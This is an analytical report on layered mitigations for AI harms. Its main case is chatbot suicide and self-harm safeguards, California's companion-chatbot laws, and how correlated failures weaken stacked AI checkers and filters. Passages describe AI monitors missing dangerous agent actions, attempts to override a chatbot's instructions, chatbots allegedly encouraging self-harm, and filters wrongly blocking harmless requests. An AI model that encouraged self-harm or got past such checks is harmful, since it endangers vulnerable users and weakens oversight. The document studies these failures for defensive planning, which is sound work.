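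A division of tasks works only if each organisation does its share. GitHub, which hosts a great deal of AI software, also has an interest in how much work the guidance assigns to hosts. With four organisations in the chain, each can blame the other three. Saeri and colleagues call this an "accountability sink", in which so many share responsibility that nobody holds it. They conclude that other actors should add layers of defence while developers and governments keep the main responsibility. This is persuasive for models that stay on a developer's own computers, but once weights are public, the developer can do so little that the host and the serving company need duties of their own.

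### The objection to technical fixes

The Knight Institute's essay disputes the assumption, which both of these positions can share, that making models and products safer will make people safer. It distinguishes a hazard, something that could lead to harm, from the harm itself, and argues that current policy rewards companies for reducing hazards one component at a time. It compares this approach to the response to Hurricane Katrina. After the levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

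For fake news, this argument implies that a country could have perfect watermarks and still have badly misinformed voters. If the local newspaper has closed and people distrust the election office, an "AI-generated" label doesn't give them a better source of news. Someone would have to pay for reporters or help the election office answer questions quickly, and a developer's safety policy covers neither task.

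The essay also questions whether companies should decide which risks matter. They lack independence, and they tend to turn new duties into work their staff already know how to do, which in an AI company often means more model testing. The essay recommends that policymakers first map the technical and organisational causes of a particular harm, and that companies bring outside experts into decisions about where to act. It cites efforts against child sexual abuse material as an example of such cooperation, in which several kinds of institution contribute expertise and share infrastructure.

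This is a good reason to start from the harm, but a weaker reason to neglect the model, because some measures are possible only at the model level. For example, a school or an election office can't supply a watermark that no developer has built. The essay finds many criticisms of model-centred policy compelling but doesn't claim to settle the debate. Its proposals would also add participants to a field where it is already easy to lose track of who is responsible. Outside experts can help choose a measure without having to carry it out, so each entry on the map still needs to name one organisation that is accountable for it.

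## A full map for one harm: suicide and self-harm in chatbot conversations

For suicide and self-harm, California law names that organisation as the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state, usually the deployer. The law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, who died at 16. *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (ABC7 News) reports that his family sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) describes similar claims against the companion chatbot company Character.AI over several teenagers' deaths. *Demandan a OpenAI porque ChatGPT habría incitado a adolescentes a autolesionarse* (Montoro, 2026) reports that US attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, seeking its profits from users who are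 minors and changes to the chatbot's design. These are allegations, and a suicide seldom has a single cause.

This map covers the risk that a general-purpose chatbot's replies make someone who is thinking about suicide or self-harm more likely to come to harm or less likely to get help. Help often starts with a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, which anyone can call or text at any hour. Derczynski and colleagues would split this into two risks, encouraging self-harm and failing to react to it. One map can cover both because most of the measures are the same, but test results for the two are very different.

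### The map

| Stage | Measure | Level | Who acts | In use in December 2026? | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release | Train the model to recognise distress and point to help | Technical research | Developer | Yes | Company and independent tests |
| Training and release | Have clinicians write and rate replies | Several levels | Developer and clinicians | Yes | Company tests |
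| Training and release | Assess risks to children before release | Policy | Deployer | Required in California from July 2027 | None yet |
| Access | Find out which users are children | Several levels | Deployer, app stores, makers of operating systems | Partly; required in California from January 2027 | Independent test found failures |
| Access | Set safer defaults for children | Product design | Deployer | Yes | Independent test, mixed results |
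| Conversation | Show a crisis line | Product design | Deployer | Yes; required in California | Independent test, mixed results |
| Conversation | Carry warning signs forward in safety summaries | Technical research | Developer | Yes | Company tests |
| Conversation | Move the conversation to a safer model | Operations | Deployer | Yes | No separate figures |
| Conversation | Remind users to take a break | Product design | Deployer | Yes | Independent test found few reminders |
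| Contact with another person | Alert a linked parent | Operations | Deployer | Yes | Independent test found it unreliable |
| Contact with another person | Alert someone an adult user has chosen | Operations | Deployer | Yes | None |
| Response | Audit the safeguards | Policy | Independent auditors | Large companies in California by January 2029 | None yet |
| Response | Sue or fine the company | Policy | Families and prosecutors | Lawsuits, yes | None |

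All the evidence in the last column is about how a chatbot behaves, and none of it shows whether fewer people harmed themselves. That would be much harder to measure, because the harm happens outside the conversation and the company often never hears of it.

### Training the model to respond

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, and the same share of a billion would be 1.5 million. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

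The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, checked them with outside clinicians and trained GPT-5 to follow them. It then reported three results for suicide and self-harm:

| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 91% of replies met the standard, up from 77% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired replies |
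| Estimate from real use | Before the update | 65% fewer replies that fell short |

OpenAI picked the conversations behind the first result because they were likely to go wrong, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. ABC7 News misread the result as meaning that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. For ordinary use, OpenAI gave only the relative fall in failures, not the rate itself, so nobody outside the company can say how rare they are. The 52% is also only a relative fall, and could describe a drop from 50 bad replies in 100 to 24, or from ten to about five.

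Clinicians also disagreed with one another. Pairs of experts reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by luck, which the statistic kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If the experts disapproved of half the replies, chance would give 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they disapproved of only a fifth, chance would give 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28, which is poor. The announcement doesn't give the share they disapproved of. Either way, experts disagreed on about one reply in four, so the 91% measures how well GPT-5 follows OpenAI's written standard, not how many of the replies clinicians would approve of.

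### Warning signs that build up

A question to a chatbot can look ordinary unless the chatbot has a record that the person wrote about despair days earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation. ChatGPT can use the note later only if there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time.

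OpenAI reports that after an update, safe responses in hard tests of suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within a single long conversation and by 39% across several conversations. It doesn't give the starting points. If these figures are relative increases in the share of safe replies, the share before the update was at most two thirds within a single conversation and 72% across several, because anything higher would now exceed 100%.

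Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. Both claims can be true, because the later tests focused on risk that emerges gradually. Still, a planner who had read only the first announcement might have decided that long conversations needed no further work.

The summaries can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could make ChatGPT treat a user as suicidal when they had been writing about a friend. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but wrong summaries for a few people would hardly change the average.

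### What the user sees

ChatGPT shows links to local crisis lines. Since August 2026, it has also put teenagers into a separate mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the mode turns on automatically if users give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The mode limits sensitive content by default. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

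Break reminders are the weakest of the product measures. In July 2026 OpenAI announced more frequent ones for teenagers. The nonprofit Common Sense Media then tested the new teen mode. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none, so the reminders apparently depend on the length of a chat, not the total time a teenager spends on the app. Even a working reminder could be the wrong message for someone in crisis, who may have nobody else to talk to after closing the app. It would be better to suggest a particular person to contact or a crisis line.

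Other parts of the product can interrupt serious conversations. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked the tester to rate it in the app store. During another conversation, about symptoms of psychosis, it asked which of two replies the tester preferred. Switching off such requests once a conversation turns serious would have almost no downside.

### Bringing in another person

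At the operations level, OpenAI has used software since October 2025 to reroute sensitive conversations that start on other models to safer ones. Contacting someone outside the conversation is a bigger step than switching models.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how this works for adults:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
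3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, ideally within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It contains no quotations from the chat.

Human review matters because genuine cases are so rare that most automated flags could be false, but it is hard to scale. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time staff. A small team can cope only if it reviews a small fraction of them, and the scheme does cover only people who have enrolled. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of staff who can't keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

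Alerting a parent can also be dangerous because the parent may be the reason the child is in distress. Teenagers who expect an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot without confiding in anyone else. Telling them about alerts in advance is fairer than surprising them, but it probably makes them more likely to stop confiding.

### What independent testers found

Common Sense Media ran the same prompts before and after the launch of teen mode. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, contained each kind of help.

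| Reply | Before teen mode | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Suicide and self-harm prompts only: named a crisis line | 88% | 77% |
| Suicide and self-harm prompts only: gave any resource | 88% | 88% |

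The share of replies naming a crisis line fell most steeply for depression, from 63% to 3%. ChatGPT also nearly stopped asking questions that could establish whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Yet the clinicians who reviewed the replies judged much of the content sound, and sometimes better than before. For many 13-year-olds, advice to tell a trusted adult may be more useful than a phone number, but some children have no such adult, which is a good reason to give both.

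Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm. It therefore did well on one of the two risks, encouragement, but much worse on the other, failing to connect someone with help, a difference that a single "self-harm safety" score would hide.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's 91% because OpenAI graded whole replies from a 2025 model against its own rules, while the testers checked a 2026 product for particular kinds of help. But a parent who read "91%" would probably expect more than 77% of replies about suicide and self-harm to mention a crisis line.

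The alerts did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and held openly alarming conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account ever received an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour. In separate testing over several weeks, four alerts arrived. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

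OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That could explain some of the failures, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. OpenAI also added the requirement to its help page only after seeing a draft of the findings, so parents were told late. In Common Sense Media's tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, so faster alerts are possible on a smaller scale.

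The study's before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of teen mode from other changes to the model over the summer, and the testers didn't calculate how often they agreed. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists figures that only OpenAI could supply, including how many families have linked accounts and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

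Evidence on rival chatbots is older. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content, but still rated them an unacceptable risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the test came before its important safety updates. The ratings are now a year old, so they are a poor basis for choosing between products.

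### Who had a say

Clinicians had a large part in the technical measures. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the October 2025 update by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI made the final design decisions about safety summaries, but experts helped decide when ChatGPT should create one, how much earlier context it should cover and how long the model should consider it.

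In its announcements of the October update, the summaries and Trusted Contact, OpenAI credits clinicians, researchers and professional bodies, but does not mention young people or bereaved families as advisers. ChatGPT lets adults choose their contact, while alerts about teenagers go to the parent whose account is linked to theirs. A teenage adviser might have objected to alerts going to a violent parent, or asked for the option to choose an aunt or a school counsellor.

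Bereaved families have had more influence through the law. Adam Raine's father publicly supported the bill that carries his son's name. The bill also gives children a small role. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must test whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests will show whether teenagers can find the crisis line, but the law doesn't require anyone to ask them what the chatbot should say first.

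### California's two laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, passed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. These requirements apply to users of all ages.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The duties below come from the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

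| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Determine users' ages, or protect everyone as if they were children | All operators | 1 January 2027 |
| Assess risks to children before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot | Operators that allow children | 1 July 2027 |
| Crisis protocol for children, safer defaults, parental controls | Operators that allow children | 1 July 2027 |
| Independent audit, then another every two years | Operators that allow children; those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 | By 1 January 2029 |

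In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition of a companion chatbot to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it.

SB 243 also requires operators to do three things for users they know to be minors: tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Adam's Law deletes these duties from January 2027, but its replacements do not start until July. For those six months, children in California will have fewer specific protections than they have now, although the general crisis protocol will stay in force.

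The crisis protocol does not require an operator to alert a parent in every case. If an operator decides that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things: notify a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar line.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent failure that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting on their behalf, can sue for damages. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

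### Does the law switch off safety summaries?

From July 2027, chatbots must have "persistent conversational memory" off by default for children, and only a parent can change the setting. The law defines this memory as the use of earlier conversations in later ones, which is how a safety summary works. Taken by itself, that definition would disable one of the few measures designed to detect when a child's condition is getting worse.

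But the next clause exempts "information necessary to ensure the child's safety", and another section lets operators use a child's personal information to protect user safety. A brief note that a child has expressed suicidal intent almost certainly qualifies, but a running file on the child's moods, friends and family probably doesn't, even if a company calls it a safety feature. OpenAI's summaries, as the company describes them, look much more like the brief note.

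The distinction makes sense because a chatbot that remembers a teenager's despair can respond more carefully, but it can also keep returning to the subject. For users aged 16 and over, the law lets companies provide memory by default only with effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the memory from reinforcing or extending earlier conversations on high-risk topics.

A more practical conflict arises when users ask a chatbot to forget. One tester described symptoms of psychosis, then said it had been a joke, and ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory. The reply doesn't show whether a separate safety summary remained. People should usually be able to delete what a company knows about them, but a child who is afraid of being found out may falsely say "I was joking".

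By default, the law will limit a child to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day, and its text makes no exception for a conversation about suicide. Operators should include a crisis line on the screen that ends the session.

### Scoring five entries

On the four tests that Goldstein and colleagues used, a planner could reasonably score five of the measures like this:

| Measure | Technical feasibility | Social feasibility | Downside risk | Impact |
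|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to respond well | High; replies have improved | High; a developer can do it alone | Low to moderate; needless referrals | Potentially high; reaches every user |
| Safety summaries | Fairly high; some factual errors | High; a developer can do it alone | Moderate; sensitive notes, some of them wrong | Moderate; helps when risk builds up |
| Alerts to parents or trusted contacts | Mixed; smaller apps are faster | Low to moderate; two people must agree to link | High for a child with an abusive parent | High for a few people, none for the rest |
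| Age assurance | Mixed; good for apps, harder on the web | Moderate; the law requires it, but many object | Moderate to high; privacy and exclusion | Indirect; other measures depend on it |
| Independent audits | High | Moderate; small companies are exempt for years | Low; mainly cost and box-ticking | Indirect and slow |

Training comes out best, mainly because it doesn't depend on the user, a parent or a correct date of birth. But a trained model can offer crisis resources too often. ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though Common Sense Media's clinicians judged that none of the 30 needed it. Teenagers who see a crisis line every time they mention homework trouble may stop noticing it.

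Age assurance has the least certain score because it protects children only by determining who gets the children's version of several other measures. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote about 1,000 prompts over a week as young teenagers, sometimes giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies but never moved the accounts to teen mode.

### Duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further and impose a duty of care, which would require chatbot companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to evaluate their products for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards that conflict with growth, and that OpenAI could probably have caught the missing referrals before launch if a law had required it to look for them.

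A general duty also covers dangers that nobody thought to list. Adam's Law lists 14 kinds of behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, from encouraging self-harm to excessive flattery, but a chatbot might well cause harm in a way that isn't on the list. The usual objection to a general duty is that companies can't tell in advance what a court will consider reasonable, so they may block harmless conversations or exclude teenagers altogether.

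California came close to adopting such a duty. An earlier version of the bill required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, and allowed punitive damages, but lawmakers removed both provisions (CalMatters, 2026). The signed law still requires companies to reasonably mitigate risks to children, but only those "identified in the risk assessment", which the company carries out itself. A company that does a less careful assessment will therefore have fewer risks to mitigate, at least until it is audited.

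Liability after the fact is also weak because it depends on the company still being able to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

### Age checks and a patchwork of laws

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective rules from social media. Ambrose objects that age checks for everyone inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal data, and would instead let parents set a "child flag" on a device, which apps and websites would have to respect. Ambrose also opposes compulsory time limits but wants lawmakers to address children's conversations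 about suicide. There is therefore broad agreement on the crisis protocol, but not on most other measures.

For apps, California's approach is similar to the child flag. The operating system asks for the user's age at account setup and passes an age bracket to the chatbot. The main difference is that California's system covers everyone, while Ambrose's is optional. The objection is stronger on the web. Eichen and Leong report that the state's proposed rules reject a user's own statement of age and allow methods such as facial analysis or government identification.

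A company can avoid these checks by treating all users as children. Adults would then also have memory turned off and sessions limited to one hour until the company actually knew they were adults. Few companies with general-purpose chatbots are likely to choose that, so many adults will probably have to prove their age.

Supporters of age checks reply that the alternatives miss children. A flag does nothing if no parent sets it, and ChatGPT's age estimates from behaviour failed in every test account. With suicide and self-harm, however, someone who is ashamed or afraid may leave when a chatbot asks for identification, and look for one that doesn't. Neither side has measured this effect. Showing crisis lines before the age check would reduce the harm it does.

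Ambrose also counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warns of a patchwork that is hard to comply with. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded trade associations' complaints that SB 1119 was too burdensome, overlapped with SB 243 and would be costly for start-ups. The final law addresses some of these complaints by removing the overlapping duties towards minors and postponing audits for smaller companies. States can also align their rules. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI, and Eichen and Leong think that largely the same techniques will satisfy both California and Colorado. A single federal law would be simpler still, but companies may use the call for simpler rules to ask for weaker ones. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are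 trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products.

Nearly all of this debate concerns children. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Age checks, parental alerts and a duty of care limited to minors would not have helped her. Trusted Contact now exists for adults, but it works only if they choose someone in advance and that person accepts an invitation explaining the role. People who have told nobody may find it hardest to choose someone.

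## Combining mitigations and testing the result

Trusted Contact can't help someone who has nobody to name, but a well-trained reply or a crisis line on the screen still might. Planners combine measures because each one fails some people whom another may help. The combination adds less when the measures fail the same people.

### The Swiss cheese model

Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this model to methods for making AI systems safe. The principle, called "defence in depth", is much older than AI. Nuclear power stations, for example, have surveillance systems and emergency plans in addition to reliable reactors.

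Layers fail independently if the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them fail is then the product of their separate failure rates:

$$P(\text{all fail})=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the whole set fails 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the single technique.

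Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only when any one layer is enough to prevent the harm. Some entries on a mitigation map are steps in a chain, and every step has to work. For an alert from Trusted Contact to help, software has to detect the danger, a reviewer has to agree, and the contact has to read the message and respond. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works only 73% of the time. A planner should count the chain as one layer with a 27% failure rate, not as three layers.

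### When layers fail together

Most real combinations fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. The correlation φ (phi) measures where. It is 0 when two layers fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. If each layer fails with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\varphi\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the result for independent layers, and the second is the extra risk from overlap. The table applies the formula to two layers that each fail 10% of the time.

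| Correlation φ | Both layers fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | The same |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.9 times as often |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5 times as often |
| 1 | 10% | 10 times as often |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still prevents nearly half of the first layer's failures, so it may be well worth adding. But a planner who assumed the layers failed independently would expect it to prevent nine tenths of them.

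Two layers' failures can be correlated even if neither layer affects the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains this with a result from software reliability research, that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two filters look for messages from people at risk of suicide, and a fifth of those messages only hint at the danger. Each filter misses half of the hints and catches everything else, so each misses 10% overall. Even if chance alone decides which hints each filter misses, both miss a quarter of the hints, or 5% of all the messages, which is five times the 1% that independent filters would both miss. Making the filters better at recognising hints would help more than adding a third filter with the same weakness.

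### AI systems often make the same mistakes

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. They had 27 programmers at two universities, who did not communicate with one another, write the same program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Independent errors would have made a majority vote among several versions extremely reliable.

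*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed a first screen of 200 tests. On a million further random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

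Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. One part of the task is to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

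Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three with a majority vote, and average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. A majority vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs share.

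How much a majority vote helps also depends on which models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

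Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a link between the models. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, possibly because they get only the hard questions wrong.

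Planners can measure how much of the expected benefit their combined mitigations deliver. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the gain from a majority vote divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. Ghanem describes a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems in which combining five programs achieved less than half of the expected gain.

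These experiments used code and exam questions, so their correlations don't carry over directly to chatbot harms. But many companies use one model to write a reply and another to check it, which also relies on the two making different mistakes.

Training methods can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. They relied on reasoning, not experiments, and were mainly concerned with catastrophes from very capable future systems. In their analysis, five weaknesses are shared by three of the cheapest methods: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. One is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations, a problem that Kutasov and colleagues met when they trained Claude on conversations resembling the test. A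 company that used all three methods would therefore have less protection than it would from three methods with separate weaknesses.

### Different levels and different mechanisms

A second layer that makes different mistakes from the first may be more useful than a more accurate one. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested software that decides whether to let an AI system carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. By the formula above, their correlation was about 0.43. Yang also paired one of the checkers with a simple filter that looks for fixed patterns in the text. The filter missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but it made different mistakes from the checker, so only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected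 under independence.

Adding a layer that works differently isn't enough if it doesn't cover the problem well. The pattern filter Yang tested missed 53% of the dangerous actions in areas its rules did not target, such as cloud computing. Yang also found no clear sign of correlation between the filter and the checkers, but had too few cases to prove that they were independent.

Measures at different levels often use different mechanisms, which is a good reason to combine levels. A help button that is always on the screen works whether or not the model detects distress. But a crisis line that appears only when a classifier detects danger will fail whenever the classifier does, even though the line belongs to product design and the classifier to technical research. Ghanem similarly points out that two companies with separate owners and staff may license the same model and so have the same blind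 spots. Independence therefore has to be measured for each pair of checks.

Human reviewers judge conversations differently from software, but the review process can lose that benefit. Ghanem warns that people who read a machine's assessment before forming their own view tend to repeat its errors. A company could show reviewers the conversation first, record their decision and only then reveal the software's score. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations still can't find the people the software missed, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the conversations it passed.

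### One wrong age estimate

A single failure can disable measures at several levels. Suppose a chatbot protects children with stricter content limits (product design), alerts to parents (operations) and a legally required time limit (policy). All three switch on only if the system classifies the user as a child, so if it misclassifies a 14-year-old as an adult, none of them applies.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, gives a formula for two barriers with a common cause of failure. With a third barrier added, it becomes

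$$P(\text{all fail})\simeq q_{cc}+(1-q_{cc})\,q_1q_2q_3$$

Here *q*<sub>cc</sub> is the probability of the common cause, in this case a wrong age. The other terms are the failure rates when the age is right. Suppose the system gets a child's age wrong 5% of the time, and each protection otherwise fails independently 10% of the time. The table compares three ways to improve on this. In the last row, one protection no longer depends on age.

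| Change | All three protections fail |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Halve the failure rate of every protection | 5.0% |
| Halve the rate of wrong ages | 2.6% |
| Apply one of the protections to everyone | 0.6% |

Improving all three protections barely reduces the risk, because most of it comes from errors in estimating age. Applying one of them to every user removes most of the risk, even if age estimates don't improve. A time limit would be a poor choice because it would inconvenience adults and cut off conversations about suicide. A well-trained reply that offers a crisis line would be better, because adults need it too.

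The collider paper makes the general point that redundancy does not imply independence. It gives the example of a particle detector whose cooling fails. Instruments can detect the failure from the coolant's flow, pressure or temperature, and a dedicated safety system can then cut the power. Similarly, a chatbot could monitor for signs of distress, give users a button to ask for help, and let a worried friend report a concern. These measures depend on three different sources of information, but a planner would still have to check whether they share another dependency, such as an overworked team that handles every report.

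### Wrongly blocked requests

Each filter that can block a request by itself also adds false alarms. If five independent filters each wrongly block 2% of good requests, together they block

$$1-0.98^5\approx 9.6\%$$

Someone who makes 20 harmless requests a day would have about two refused. If the filters all wrongly flagged the same harmless requests, the combined false alarm rate would stay at 2%. Filters that err independently therefore catch more harmful requests together, but their false alarms add up.

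One remedy is to block a request only when at least two of the five filters flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, this reduces wrongful blocks from 9.6% to 0.4%. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the share that gets through rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,200. That trade-off could be acceptable for many products. Correlated errors would make the results worse, so a company should measure both rates before adopting the rule.

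A filter that can't detect a particular problem adds false alarms without adding any protection against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with a model of an insurance company's chatbot, using assumed rather than measured failure rates. The chatbot's own refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers together let through 6% of users' direct attempts to override its instructions. But they stop none of the attempts to retrieve documents that a user has no right to see. To stop those, the company needs to check each user's permission to open each document, which reduces successful attempts to 2%. The two filters also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

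### Safer text for some people, worse text for others

An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of users. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the amount of toxic text produced by a model with 1.4 billion parameters, meaning text so rude or disrespectful that it might drive people out of a discussion. In one experiment they filtered the training documents by an automated toxicity score, and the strictest filter kept only 22% of them.

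The resulting model wrote less toxic text but became worse at predicting ordinary text, and the decline was largest for text about or by marginalised groups. Among the ethnic groups in the test, the decline was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the model had predicted best before filtering. Its predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the English more typical of white Americans. The model was already worse at African-American English, so filtering widened the gap.

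*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar effects in GPT-2 with several other detoxification methods. The study measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

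Another method let the researchers vary the strength of the intervention. Without the intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. People who compared the models' writing also found that the altered models' text was more likely to go off topic when a prompt was in African-American English.

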